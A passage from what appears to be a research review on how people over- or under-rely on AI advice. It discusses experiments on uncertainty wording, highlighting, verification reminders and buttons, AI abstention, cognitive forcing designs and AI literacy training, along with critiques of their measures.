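People seem to respond much more strongly to expressions of uncertainty in settings other than the medical experiment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of those introduced by "I believe it's" and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's". In the medical experiment, people still agreed with more than 70% of the answers that expressed doubt, perhaps because each also included reasons and links.

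### Highlights and standing reminders

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in a trial with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, about half of it bad, and could change their answers. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with uncertain words highlighted, with a reminder to verify it, or with the final answer left out.

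On the logic questions, highlighting made people keep their own answer more often when the advice was wrong. They also followed correct advice somewhat less, though that change was not significant. So highlighting seems to have lowered reliance in general. It also worsened people's opinion of the advice.

In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, by contrast, colour highlighting made people more accurate on the task that the AI tended to get wrong. The results may differ because of what was highlighted. Spatharioti and colleagues marked a particular measurement, which people could ask about again. Bo's team marked words to which the model had given a low probability, but a word such as "big" can have a low probability because "large" would fit too, even when the model's confidence in the fact is high.

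With the reminder, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong on the logic questions. It had no such benefit for the jars. The improvement is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer and so couldn't indicate which ones were wrong. The reminder may have prompted people to reread the argument, or the result may be due to chance, since each person answered only two logic questions and the team made many comparisons. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder.

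Their main measure of appropriate reliance also needs careful interpretation. It divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Someone who follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice scores 1.33. If a remedy cuts these rates to 40% and 20%, the score rises to 2, although the gap is still 20 percentage points and the person now ignores most of the right advice. None of the three remedies significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

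### Systems that decline to answer

Having an AI decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong intervenes earlier in the consultation, before people see an answer they could adopt. The answers it does give are also more reliable on average, but it is still unclear how people treat them.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied abstention with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and some clearly worse ones. One AI gave advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told participants that the other AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. Both AIs gave advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often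 people switched to the recommended option.

| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The fall among everyone else was not significant. For people who thought of themselves as experts, an AI that sometimes declined to advise seems to have prevented a loss of interest. When their first choice was poor, they accepted 57% of the constant adviser's advice early on and 41% later, compared with 61% and 67% for the AI that sometimes declined.

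Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion. Those who had the selective AI reported less mental effort, but the team estimates that this reduced effort explains only 2.3 percentage points of the difference in acceptance, which was about 15 points.

The comparison may also make the AI that declined look better than it should. On two of the middle decisions, the constant adviser told people to switch to the other good option even if they had already chosen well. Confident people may therefore have lost patience with pointless advice rather than with advice in general. The team found no sign that people who faced more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the group was small.

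All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether people would become better at spotting bad advice. Greater acceptance of the AI's remaining answers is desirable if it declines the right questions, but if it declines the wrong ones, confident users may make more mistakes by following its advice. The researchers also cite other work in which people found refusals frustrating.

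### A button for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a remedy for people who never check an AI's answers. They randomly assigned 477 people to one of eight versions of a health assistant that gave them false information. Each version was either more or less conversational and had either no verification aid or one of three. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a report from Penn State, describes the three aids as a small warning icon, a button that people had to click before continuing and an optional button. Both buttons let people see whether evidence supported the answer.

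People found the false information more credible when the AI was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that conversation suppresses the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and lack judgment. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, so the effect wasn't limited to subtle mistakes.

The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. That is far more than the share who click on sources in Google's AI summaries, but these participants sent only one prompt to an unfamiliar assistant they were supposed to be testing. People who use an assistant many times a week might pay less attention to a prominent button.

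People who click voluntarily may already have doubts, so the required button gives the fairer test. But the assistant gave everyone false information, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Liao and Sundar show that verification can restore some scepticism. To show that it helps people tell true answers from false ones, they would need to give some people true answers and find that checking maintained or raised their trust.

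### Thinking before the answer appears

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped less for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who might be expected to need more help.

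Later evidence is mixed on whether such designs improve discrimination. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, answering first slightly reduced it.

Everyone in Bo's trial gave their own answer first, and one group then had to work out the AI's recommendation from its reasoning. In the jar task, this meant doing the last step of the calculation themselves. This group was better at keeping their own answers when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer. In the jar task, they were also more likely to ignore advice that would have helped.

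The design makes the AI's answer harder to obtain, but not easier to check. Someone who does the last multiplication learns what the AI would have said, but not whether it counted the layers of chickpeas correctly. The extra effort might be better spent on the step most likely to be wrong.

Answering first also suits a law-school puzzle better than a question about an unfamiliar drug, where the person has no answer to commit to.

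### Training people to use AI

Training can cover every step of a consultation. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in improving prompts and judging answers. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

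| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts was not significant, and the other three differences were. But the workshop's effect on accepting prompts did not differ significantly between complete and incomplete ones, so pupils may just have become more willing to reject any suggestion. There is better evidence that they became more discerning about the chatbot's answers, because trained pupils distinguished more sharply between answers to complete prompts and answers to incomplete ones. This comparison is also imperfect, because it covers only prompts that the pupils had accepted, and the two groups accepted different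 ones.

The workshop may also have made replacing a complete prompt less harmful to pupils' scores. Untrained pupils scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a complete prompt than on problems where they kept it. Trained pupils did not score lower when they replaced one, perhaps because they had learned what a good prompt needs to contain.

Clerc and colleagues couldn't assign pupils individually and used whole classes, so the trained classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The gain of about one point out of 20 is small for two hours of teaching, though it would be worthwhile if it lasted and carried over to other subjects. The researchers cite an earlier trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

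Training can also make people more distrustful without improving their judgment. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about generative AI, including how it can produce political disinformation. Afterwards, people were more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false. The study was about news, not chatbot answers, but a lesson made up mainly of AI's most glaring mistakes could easily have the same effect on how people treat chatbots.

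### Hints and other untested proposals

The hints Liu and colleagues proposed about what a system can do would act when people choose a tool and word their question. The closest evidence is not encouraging. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people's beliefs about how strong their model was had no significant effect on their results. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts who had read that their AI would be selective about when it gave advice still accepted that advice about as often as the others did, until they first saw it decline to give any. Reading a description of a system may affect people less than using it for a few minutes.

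A fair trial of hints would include tasks just beyond what the AI can do. A good hint would lead people to use the AI for tasks it handles well and not for the others. A hint that increased use for both would promote the AI without helping people judge when to use it.

Other proposals concern how people read the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and using software to highlight contradictions. Highlighting seems promising because people already respond to contradictions they notice, but the software would have to avoid flagging right answers. Degachi and colleagues showed people more of how a system works. This may lower satisfaction, and their study didn't test whether it improves judgment.

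Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that designers should first ask whether anyone wants the information. They say people look for an explanation when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. Someone planning their finances, for example, might skip a section headed "limitations" because it would worry them. This could help explain why so many links go unopened, but the paper argues for a line of research and does not yet offer a design to try.

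Wolczynski's team proposes adjusting how often an AI declines to give advice to suit each user's view of their own expertise. Their results give this some support, since people's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to an AI that declined, while their actual accuracy did not. But this is also a reason for caution, because a system that followed the proposal would offer less advice to anyone who felt sure of themselves, including those who were wrong.
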